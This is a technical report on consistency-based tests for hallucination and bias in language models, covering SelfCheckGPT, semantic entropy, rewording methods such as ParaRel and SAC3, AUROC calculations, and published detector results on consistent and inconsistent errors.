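# Consistency tests for hallucination and bias in language models: what they detect and what they miss

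## What a consistency test can and cannot show

A consistency test checks a language model by comparing answers that should match or differ in a known way. The simplest version repeats a question word for word. Other versions reword the question, add irrelevant context, ask something that follows logically from the first answer, put the question to a second model, or change the gender or race of a person in the prompt. Testers treat inconsistency as a sign of error or bias. These tests are attractive because nobody has to know the right answer in advance.

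Suppose a tester asks two models five times each for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. The first model has no settled answer and guesses: Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney, Canberra. The second has learned a common mistake from its training text and answers "Sydney" every time. A tester who doesn't know the capital can tell from the first model's mixed replies that something is wrong, but can't distinguish the second model's replies from those of a reliable model.

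Both patterns occur in real systems. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts in May 2025 produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, which woman first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. The model persistently chose Rosa Parks, even when they shuffled the sample questions that came before this one in the prompt. Claudette Colvin had refused to give up her seat nine months before Parks did.

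### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random in proportion to them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability of token i at temperature T:

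P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature raises that to 0.88, and doubling it lowers it to 0.62.

At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the output should never vary, "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). The output of hosted models can still vary because each request shares a batch with other people's requests and successive requests may run on different processors. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation on several types of chip and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

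Repeating a question shows how a model spreads its probability over possible answers, but not whether the most likely answer is true. If a false answer has a probability of 0.99, five draws will all return it about 95% of the time. If it has a probability of 0.4, that happens about 1% of the time.

### Hallucination, confabulation and self-consistent error

In the rest of this report, a hallucination is a fluent output that is false or unsupported, whatever its cause. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for plausible, confident falsehoods, and some researchers avoid it because its meaning varies between fields.

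Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define a narrower class of errors called confabulations. These are claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names G12D. They exclude errors learned from bad training data, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. These errors can look like confabulations to a user, but they can stay the same from one sample to the next.

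A self-consistent error is a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) test for such errors by taking the model's answer at temperature zero, drawing 15 more at temperature 0.5, and checking whether the answers in every pair entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. If all 16 answers entail one another and the answer is wrong, the error counts as self-consistent. The label depends somewhat on the number of samples. A false answer that the model gives 95% of the time will appear in all 15 draws in only 46% of trials. In the rest, at least one draw differs, so the error is classed as inconsistent.

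A model can repeat a falsehood even though its parameters encode the correct fact. Calling a repeated error a false belief is therefore imprecise, though it does little harm as shorthand. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) reliably answered correctly when asked directly, then looked for equivalent prompts that drew out wrong answers. The models gave between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers with high certainty.

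### What disagreement proves and agreement does not

Logic alone shows that a model has made at least one mistake if it names both Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalize this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. When questions are related in a way that a person can verify, their true answers must be related in a corresponding way. If a model's answers are not related that way, at least one is wrong. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check cannot show which. One violation proves that a model is inconsistent, but for most properties it is very hard to prove that a model is consistent on every input.

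Different answers show that at least one is wrong only if they cannot all be true. Farquhar and colleagues report a false alarm in which a model dated the launch of a British satellite broadcaster's digital service to "1998" in one sample and to "1 October 1998" in others. Their software counted these as different meanings and flagged the answer.

Two matching answers may both be true or both be false. Inferring truth from agreement requires the further assumption, stated in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), that facts stay stable across samples while hallucinated content varies.

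How strongly agreement between samples indicates a correct answer depends on how often wrong answers match. Suppose a model always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and the other 40% incorrectly. Let c be the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Among the questions on which two samples agree, the share answered correctly is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4c). This share is 99% when c is 0.01 and 75% when c is 0.5. When c is 1, it is 60%, the same as the model's overall accuracy, so agreement gives the tester no new information about whether an answer is correct.

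The value of c depends on the question as well as the model. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers, so random guesses seldom match. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so any two wrong replies must match. A model that flips a coin on such questions will give five identical replies one time in sixteen. If the training text often repeats a falsehood, c can be close to 1 even when there are thousands of other possible wrong answers. Checks for self-contradiction also miss consistent errors, and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out that many factual hallucinations produce no internal contradiction.

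Crossing consistency with correctness gives four cases:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Samples or prompts agree** | Fado is the national music of Portugal. The test passes it. | Rosa Parks was the first to refuse to give up her seat. The test passes it, and the error goes unnoticed. |
| **Samples or prompts disagree** | A hare is faster than a tortoise, from a model that under other prompts picks the tortoise. The test flags a correct answer. | Kalai's birthday is 3 July, or 15 June, or 1 January. The test catches it. |

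The fado answers come from Farquhar and colleagues' samples of LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, a 2023 model. The hare example comes from Ganesh and colleagues, again with Llama 3 8B Instruct. People find it odd because the test marks a true statement as suspect. Ganesh and colleagues defend the flag. They argue that if a right answer depends on how someone happened to arrange the prompt, it could have been wrong under another arrangement, and they think it deserves as much caution as an unstable wrong answer. Their argument is persuasive for someone deciding whether to rely on a model, but the flag is still a false positive for someone counting true and false statements.

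Both off-diagonal cases matter in practice, as a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues shows. They put 4,326 short factual questions to four models that were at or near the frontier when the queries ran in February 2026. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they were not. The check cut the wrong answers of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 44% of questions to 14%, but also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from 30% to 20% and right answers from 37% to 34%. About a third of GPT-5's errors and two thirds of Claude's therefore remained. Some of the remaining errors may be guesses that happened to match, or pairs that the model misjudged, so these shares do not measure how many errors were self-consistent. Two answers per question is also a very small sample.

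Ganesh and colleagues provide more direct evidence that such methods respond to stability. They computed four common uncertainty scores for 16 older open models, from GPT-J 6B to Llama 3 8B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. At the 5% significance level, the average scores separated stable from unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and question set, but right from wrong answers in only 6. Their summary, that detectors pick up consistency and not correctness, is a bit stronger than these results support, since 6 of 12 is still some signal and averaging by model discards detail.

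### Bias takes two questions

Bias here means a systematic tilt, not justified by the task, toward or against a group, a viewpoint or an answer's position. Much of the literature focuses on social groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) divides the subject into representational bias (such as stereotypes), allocational bias (who gets money, opportunities or services) and differences in quality of service.

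To test for bias, a tester can change only the group mentioned in the prompt and check whether the answer changes. If a model recommends bail for a defendant but not when the prompt gives a different race, at least one of the two answers is unjustified. This assumes that the group is irrelevant to the task. A doctor's estimate of prostate cancer risk, for example, should change with the patient's sex.

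Testers also have to check whether an answer that never changes is biased. Kalai and colleagues quote an item from a well-known bias benchmark in which a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that names the Muslim in every sample, whichever man the prompt mentions first, is perfectly consistent but biased against Muslims.

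A consistency test can also miss unequal treatment caused by criteria that look neutral. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes direct discrimination, which is explicitly based on group membership, from indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule produces unequal treatment. For example, a model that marks down loan applicants by postcode may return the same decision when a tester changes the stated race but not the address. Fluri and colleagues observe that most fairness metrics test whether predictions stay the same across people or populations, not whether they are correct. Such a metric will not detect a problem when two applicants receive the same wrong decision.

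### Measuring a detector with AUROC

Most studies of error detection report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

Suppose a detector repeats each question ten times and counts how many replies differ from the original answer. Three wrong answers score 9, 7 and 0, and three right answers score 5, 2 and 0, which makes nine pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The wrong answers with scores of 9 and 7 each rank above all three right answers, which gives 6. The wrong answer with a score of 0 ties with one right answer and ranks below the other two, which adds 0.5. The AUROC is 6.5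 / 9, or 0.72.

The respectable overall AUROC averages two very different results. For the two errors that scattered, the detector ranks all six pairs correctly, an AUROC of 1. For the repeated error, it scores half a point out of three, or 0.17, far worse than chance. This detector gives a repeated error the lowest possible score, so the error can at best tie with a right answer, and it ranks below every right answer that varies between samples.

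Published results also show that consistency tests detect inconsistent errors much better than consistent ones. Farquhar and colleagues scored answers by semantic entropy, a measure of how widely samples spread over different meanings. Their average AUROC was 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023. They regard this as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because their wrong answers include consistent errors, which the method was not designed to find. Tan and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

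When both classes of error are compared against the same correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by how common each class is. If one error in five were self-consistent, an AUROC of 0.46 on those errors and 0.88 on the rest would average to 0.80. A detector can therefore score 0.80 overall while doing no better than chance on a fifth of the errors.

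## Asking the same question many times

Resampling means giving a model the same prompt several times, with randomness switched on, and measuring how much its answers differ. Many detectors use this idea. Two early ones, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, both from 2023, are still used as baselines in 2026 evaluations.

### SelfCheckGPT

When Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SELFCHECKGPT*, described their method, ChatGPT's users saw only its text and not its token probabilities. Existing checks needed either those probabilities or an external database of facts. Manakul and colleagues wanted a test that needed neither. They assumed that known facts stay stable across samples while invented ones vary. The test has four steps:

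1. The tester asks the model for a passage at temperature zero. This is the main answer, the one to be checked.
2. The tester sends the same prompt 20 more times at a temperature of 1.
3. Software splits the main answer into sentences and compares each sentence with each of the 20 samples.
4. The software averages the 20 comparisons into a score for the sentence, from 0 if every sample supports it to 1 if none does.

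Averaging the sentence scores gives a score for the whole passage.

In the most accurate version, a language model makes the comparisons. It reads one sample and answers yes or no to the question of whether that sample supports the sentence. With N samples, the score of sentence i is

S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xₙ

where xₙ is 0 for a yes, 1 for a no and 0.5 for anything else. If the main answer puts a politician's birth in Leeds and 14 of the 20 samples do not support this, the sentence scores 0.7. A sample that never mentions the birthplace doesn't support the sentence either. A true but obscure detail can therefore score as badly as an invented one.

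Manakul and colleagues also tried four other ways of comparing a sentence with the samples:

- An entailment classifier, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another, estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.
- BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, finds the closest sentence in each sample. The less similar these are on average, the higher the score.
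- A question-writing program turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. A second program answers them from the main answer and again from each sample, and the score reflects the mismatches.
- A simple word count over all the passages finds the rarest word in the sentence. A name or date that hardly ever appears in the samples gives a high score.

For the test, GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences and judged 40% entirely wrong, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate.

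Manakul and colleagues reported the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. A random detector would score 0.73, the share of sentences that are false, so a score of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. The table also includes results for detecting accurate sentences and the correlation between each method's passage scores and human scores.

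| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.730 | 0.270 | – |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities, averaged | 0.832 | 0.540 | 0.570 |
| BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.442 | 0.582 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.843 | 0.481 | 0.611 |
| Rarest word | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.647 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.925 | 0.661 | 0.741 |
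| Yes-or-no question to a language model | 0.934 | 0.671 | 0.783 |

The two best versions clearly outperformed GPT-3's own token probabilities, even though they used only text. Performance depended heavily on the comparison method, and BERTScore was worse than the token probabilities at identifying accurate sentences.

A further experiment gives a rough idea of what the samples miss. Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article and asked the language model the same yes-or-no question. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.783 to 0.859. On the hardest task, finding entirely wrong sentences in passages that were not wholly invented, the precision-recall score rose from 0.53 to 0.65. Some of this gap presumably comes from false sentences that GPT-3 repeated across samples, and some from true details that the samples left out.

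### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT scores a statement, whereas semantic entropy scores a question by the spread of meanings among the answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature* in 2024. The procedure is:

1. Draw several answers. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at a temperature of 1.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster. If the two answers entail each other, the new one joins that cluster. If it matches none, it starts another.
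3. Let p be the share of the answers in each cluster, and compute H = −Σ p ln p, summing over the clusters.

Step 2 depends on the question as well as the answers. "Paris" makes no claim on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". The experiments on short questions used GPT-3.5 to judge whether answers meant the same thing, and its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

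Suppose a model gives ten answers about the capital of Australia: six say Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat because the calculation uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

Now suppose all ten answers are "Sydney". They form one cluster with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten answers of "Canberra" would also give 0. The formula uses only the cluster sizes, so the entropy doesn't depend on which cluster is correct. Six answers of "Sydney", three of "Canberra" and one of "Melbourne" give 0.90 nats, just as before.

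Counting answers in this way, which Farquhar and colleagues call the discrete version, needs only the text of the answers. Their main version uses token probabilities, when these are available, to weight each answer by its probability. Longer answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so this version averages the log-probability per token. They concede that this adjustment has little theoretical justification, though it has worked in practice. The two versions performed about equally well.

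### The Nature experiments

The main experiments covered five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school arithmetic. Six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered 400 test questions from each set, giving 30 combinations of task and model. Some of the questions came with a passage containing the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes with them. GPT-4 then compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong.

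Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, which treats every different wording as a different answer. Showing the model a list of its other attempts and then asking whether its answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained to predict mistakes from the model's internal activations scored 0.687. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for each model family and size.

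Two published examples show why semantic entropy does better than naive entropy. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave several differently worded answers that all placed refineries and power plants in the industrial sector of construction. Naive entropy wrongly flagged this as a confabulation, whereas semantic entropy put the answers in one cluster and did not flag them. The same model's answers about the protein STARD10 variously described it as regulating the cell's internal skeleton, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and the breakdown of fats. STARD10 transports lipids, so both measures were right to flag those answers.

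Farquhar and colleagues say that the method doesn't guarantee factual accuracy, because "it does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad". But they argue that confabulations were a principal kind of error in these models, because the trained classifier did worse than the method even though it can learn to recognize other kinds of error too. This evidence is only suggestive, because the classifier was simple (logistic regression on the model's final hidden state), which may be why it did worse.

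### From short answers to biographies

Long passages are harder to compare. If a model rewrites a biography, the second sentence may describe the person's family in one version and their career in the next. The two sentences differ in meaning, but that shows only that the model has no fixed order for its facts. SelfCheckGPT avoids the problem by comparing each sentence with a whole sample. Farquhar and colleagues instead turn each claim back into questions:

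1. A language model breaks the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. Software computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, then averages the result over the six questions.

For example, if a biography says that someone trained as an architect, one question might be "What profession did this person train for?" Three answers of "architect" would give that question an entropy of 0. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the procedure assigns that question the maximum entropy.

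GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims in them, 45 were false. The method separated true claims from false ones better than two simpler checks, both of which asked GPT-4 whether the claim was true. One of these checks did slightly better when the tester discarded more than the most suspect fifth of the claims. Most of the method's mistakes came from poorly targeted questions. The method also requires a lot of computation, because six questions with three answers each add 18 answers per claim, or roughly 130 for an average biography in this set.

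### When the software misjudges meaning

The reliability of semantic entropy depends on how the answers are clustered. The two-way rule caused the false alarm over the satellite broadcaster's launch date, "1998" or "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the answers go into separate clusters. Farquhar and colleagues print three of the samples, two with the full date and one with the year. That two-to-one split gives an entropy of 0.64 nats, the same as if the model had named two different years.

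For the biographies they used a looser rule, which counts two answers as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this rule the year and the full date would match, but a vague answer can also link two incompatible ones. For example, the first sample might be "1998" and the next two "1 October 1998" and "12 May 1998". If the software compares new answers only with the first member of a cluster, both dates join the "1998" cluster and the contradiction between them goes undetected.

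Some later studies do not use entailment. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) needed a method that would work in several languages, so they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough. Native speakers helped choose the threshold. Similarity is a weaker test than entailment because two sentences that differ only in a date or a digit can be very similar and still contradict each other. Scores published as "semantic entropy" may therefore come from rather different detectors.

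### What more samples buy

If a model gives a particular false answer with probability p each time it is sampled, n independent samples will all give that answer with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and ten samples, this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The table shows how often a false answer passes the test because every sample repeats it.

| Probability of the false answer | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
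|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

If a model gives its usual answer with probability p, a tester needs about 3/(1 − p) samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one different answer. That is 29 samples for p = 0.9, 299 for p = 0.99 and about 3,000 for p = 0.999. Extra samples therefore quickly expose errors that the model makes only some of the time, but errors it makes almost every time can take hundreds or thousands of samples to find.

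Even when the samples disagree, the disagreement may be only weak evidence of an error. A model that gives a correct answer with probability 0.9 will still give at least one different answer in 65% of sets of ten samples. Taking more samples only gives a more precise estimate of how often the model gives that answer, which limits how well any detector can work from one model's samples alone.

Manakul and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT improved as they added samples, but each additional sample helped less. When ChatGPT made the comparisons, cutting the number of samples from 20 to 4 lowered the correlation with human scores only from 0.783 to 0.765.

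The sampling settings also matter. Suppose the choice between a false answer and a true one comes down to a single token, and the false one has probability 0.9 at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers this to 0.75, and the chance of ten identical false answers falls from 35% to about 6%. But the same change makes correct answers less stable, so it produces more false alarms.

Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens, which has the opposite effect. Farquhar and colleagues used a common setting called top-p, with a value of 0.9, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches 0.9 and drops the rest. If the decisive token of a false answer already has a probability of 0.9 or more, the sampler drops every alternative, and repeated sampling will never reveal one. The percentages in the table apply to sampling without such a cut-off, so they are too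 optimistic for these errors.

### How the detectors perform in 2026

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, with 16 detectors run on 17 datasets, including question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and software tool use. The main results cover four open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. Every detector that needed sampled answers received the same five for each question. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers by comparing them with references.

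The next table gives the range of AUROC across the four models for five of the detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens are under the model. In self-evaluation, the model judges whether its answer is correct. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect errors from the model's internal activations. TriviaQA contains ordinary trivia questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions chosen to elicit common misconceptions.

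| Detector | Average over all datasets | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.54–0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment classifier | 0.62–0.70 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.66–0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.65–0.73 | 0.76–0.91 | 0.56–0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.67–0.72 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.55–0.60 |
| SAPLMA | 0.73–0.78 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 |

SelfCheckGPT works well on trivia, where it roughly equals the trained classifier. On misconceptions its score falls by at least 15 points for every model, and semantic entropy comes close to chance. This would be expected if models repeat popular falsehoods consistently. SAPLMA holds up better, but it was trained on labelled answers from the same dataset. The TruthfulQA figures are also imprecise. For Llama 3.2 3B the test set had 154 answers, and the 95% confidence interval for SelfCheckGPT's score of 0.66 runs from 0.57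 to 0.76.

The pattern was similar on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy scored 0.70 on TriviaQA and 0.57 on TruthfulQA, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.72 and 0.63, and SAPLMA scored 0.87 and 0.81.

Semantic entropy averaged about 0.6 overall, far below the 0.79 of the *Nature* study, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, a smaller entailment model in place of GPT-3.5, and many tasks the method wasn't designed for. On mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.51, while SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 with the same samples and entailment model. One likely reason is that two long solutions rarely entail each other fully, even when they reach the same result, so nearly every sample becomes its own cluster. On short trivia questions, where clustering is easier, semantic entropy came much closer to the *Nature*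 result.

The benchmark's scoring rule hides cases where a detector ranks right answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Li and colleagues used the test data to choose the direction of each detector's score, so they would have reversed the score of such a detector. No result in their main tables is below 0.5, and semantic entropy's 0.55 on TruthfulQA could have been 0.45 before reversal.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) openly reports such a reversal. Four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered 50 questions from each of three sets: TruthfulQA, real Google queries and school science questions. This gave 600 answers. With five samples per question, a measure of agreement between the samples reached an AUROC of 0.638 over all the answers, and the models' ratings of their own claims reached 0.688. Semantic entropy originally scored 0.473, slightly worse than chance, and reached 0.527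 only after Cherif reversed it.

Cherif attributes this to the small models converging on common misconceptions when they were wrong and phrasing correct answers in more varied ways. This is plausible, but the breakdown by dataset doesn't support it well. On TruthfulQA, where misconceptions should matter most, uncorrected semantic entropy pointed in the right direction, with an AUROC of about 0.55 (0.69 for Qwen2.5 3B, the largest model). The strongest reversal, at 0.30, came from the school science questions, where the four models made only five errors in 200 answers in total. The study therefore shows that semantic entropy can fail on small models, but provides little evidence about why.

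None of these benchmarks includes a frontier model. The closest evidence comes from Kalai and colleagues, who ran a two-answer check on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and found that many errors remained.

### Other languages

Models make more mistakes in languages for which they have less training text. Datta and colleagues tested whether detectors get worse at the same rate, using questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu and two Mistral and two Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On one question, Llama 70B correctly named the capital of Irion County, Texas, in English and German but gave two different wrong answers in Hindi and Bengali.

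On questions about capitals, average accuracy was 77% in English and about 28% in Bengali, a drop of about 49 percentage points. The detectors' AUROC changed much less. In points, the drop in accuracy was about six times the change for SelfCheckGPT and about five times the change for semantic entropy. In Urdu, the ratios were about seven and four.

This comparison makes the detectors look slightly more robust than they are, because accuracy can fall from 77% almost to zero, while a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 can lose only 25 points before it is no better than chance. The result is still encouraging, because it suggests that many of a model's errors in Bengali are as detectable as its errors in English.

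Classifiers that use the model's internal activations beat both resampling methods in every language, but they needed labelled examples in each one. When Datta and colleagues trained one type of classifier only on English, its AUROC on the capitals questions was on average 30% lower in Bengali and 35% lower in Urdu than in English. Resampling needs no such training, which is an advantage where no labelled answers exist.

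### Cost and cheaper estimators

Sampling repeatedly makes detection slower because the model has to generate each extra answer. Li and colleagues timed the detectors on Llama 3.2 3B with up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds per 100 examples, SelfCheckGPT with the entailment classifier took 441 seconds, and semantic entropy took 444 seconds. Most of the difference came from generating five more answers per question. Perplexity and SelfCheckGPT had the same AUROC in these runs, 0.77, although the test sets were small.

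Perplexity is cheap because it uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway while writing its answer. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ)

An answer of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.33. The minimum is 1, which occurs when every token has a probability of 1. Unusual wording raises perplexity even when the model is confident about the facts. Semantic entropy was designed to solve this problem. A false answer that the model gives with near certainty has a perplexity close to 1, so neither this check nor resampling detects it.

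A semantic entropy probe estimates semantic entropy without repeated sampling. It is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations during a single answer to predict how much further answers would vary. It needs multiple samples only for training. Li and colleagues included such a probe but trained it on answers labeled right or wrong, so their results don't show how well it replaces sampling.

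Testers can also save money by resampling only some of the questions. Cherif proposes a program that estimates the risk of each question, sends the 40% with the lowest risk to an entailment classifier, and uses the five-sample methods for the rest. This reduces the average number of extra model calls per question from five to about three. Cherif estimates the resulting AUROC at 0.634, compared with 0.688 for using the best method on every question, and describes the estimate as an upper bound because it depends on how accurately the program estimates risk.

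## Rewording the question or reordering its options

Resampling keeps the prompt fixed, so it can only reveal answers the model gives to that exact wording. A model may give a false answer with a probability of 0.99 under one wording and hardly ever under another. Ten samples with the first wording will all return the false answer about 90% of the time, while asking once with the second wording will probably expose it.

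The number of rewordings a tester needs depends on what share of equivalent wordings produce the same false answer. The calculation is the same as for repeated samples, with this share in place of the false answer's probability. If half of all equivalent wordings produce the false answer, five randomly chosen rewordings will all repeat it about 3% of the time. Rewording can therefore catch errors that depend on the wording, including some that a model makes with high certainty under only one prompt, but it can't catch errors that appear under every wording.

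### ParaRel

Before chatbots became common, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced ParaRel in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. ParaRel is a collection of 328 sentence templates for 38 relations, such as where someone was born or who makes a product. They used it to test BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, older models that fill in a missing word. A consistent model should give the same television network for "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". The consistency score is the share of template pairs for which a model gives the same answer.

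BERT-large, the highest-scoring model, scored 61.1% for consistency, even though it only had to choose from a list of plausible answers. It got 48.1% of the facts right under a standard template but only 29.5% under every template. Depending on the template, it gave the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw as Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg.

Elazar and colleagues measured correctness separately from consistency, and their results show that a model can be consistent but wrong. A program that always gives the most common answer for a relation is 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate. In their example, BERT-large wrongly named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under all three templates. When it got a fact wrong under every template, two templates gave the same wrong answer 48.1% of the time, so a check with one rewording would miss almost half of these errors.

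They also trained BERT-base to give matching answers across templates. Without the model's usual training objective, consistency on new relations rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. When they kept that objective, consistency rose to 64.0% and accuracy to 47.4%.

### SAC3

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, turned rewording into an error detector for chatbots. One of their examples asks GPT-3.5 whether 3691 is a prime number. It is, but the model answered that it isn't because it is divisible by 7 and 13. Two repeats of the question also got a "no". Three rewordings, such as "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?", all got the correct answer. (One of the repeats gave the factors as 7 and 19, so a check that compared explanations as well as verdicts might have raised the alarm without any rewording.)

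The part of the method that uses rewording has five steps:

1. Take the model's answer to the original question.
2. Ask a language model for ten questions with the same meaning.
3. Ask it whether each new question really is equivalent to the original, and drop any that aren't.
4. Put each remaining question to the model under test.
5. Ask a language model whether each new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original question and answer. Score 0 for yes and 1 for no, and average the scores.

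With one answer to each of k rewordings, the score is

Z = (1/k) Σⱼ C(original pair, pair j)

where C is the 0 or 1 from step 5. If seven of ten rewordings contradict the original answer, Z is 0.7.

Step 5 compares question-answer pairs because rewording a question can reverse the answer without changing the claim. Answering "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" makes the same claim as answering "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors besides 1 and itself?"

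The table compares the AUROC of this method with that of ten repeats of the original question, both using GPT-3.5.

| Question set | Repeating | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| Did this state ever have a senator from this college? | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Natural Questions (real Google queries) | 0.705 | 0.772 |

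The near-perfect scores in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. Every number in the first set is prime, and Zhang and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, always in the form "No, it is not a prime number". A model that said "yes" to every reworded question would therefore get a perfect AUROC. The senator set has the same weakness, because the right answer is always "no".

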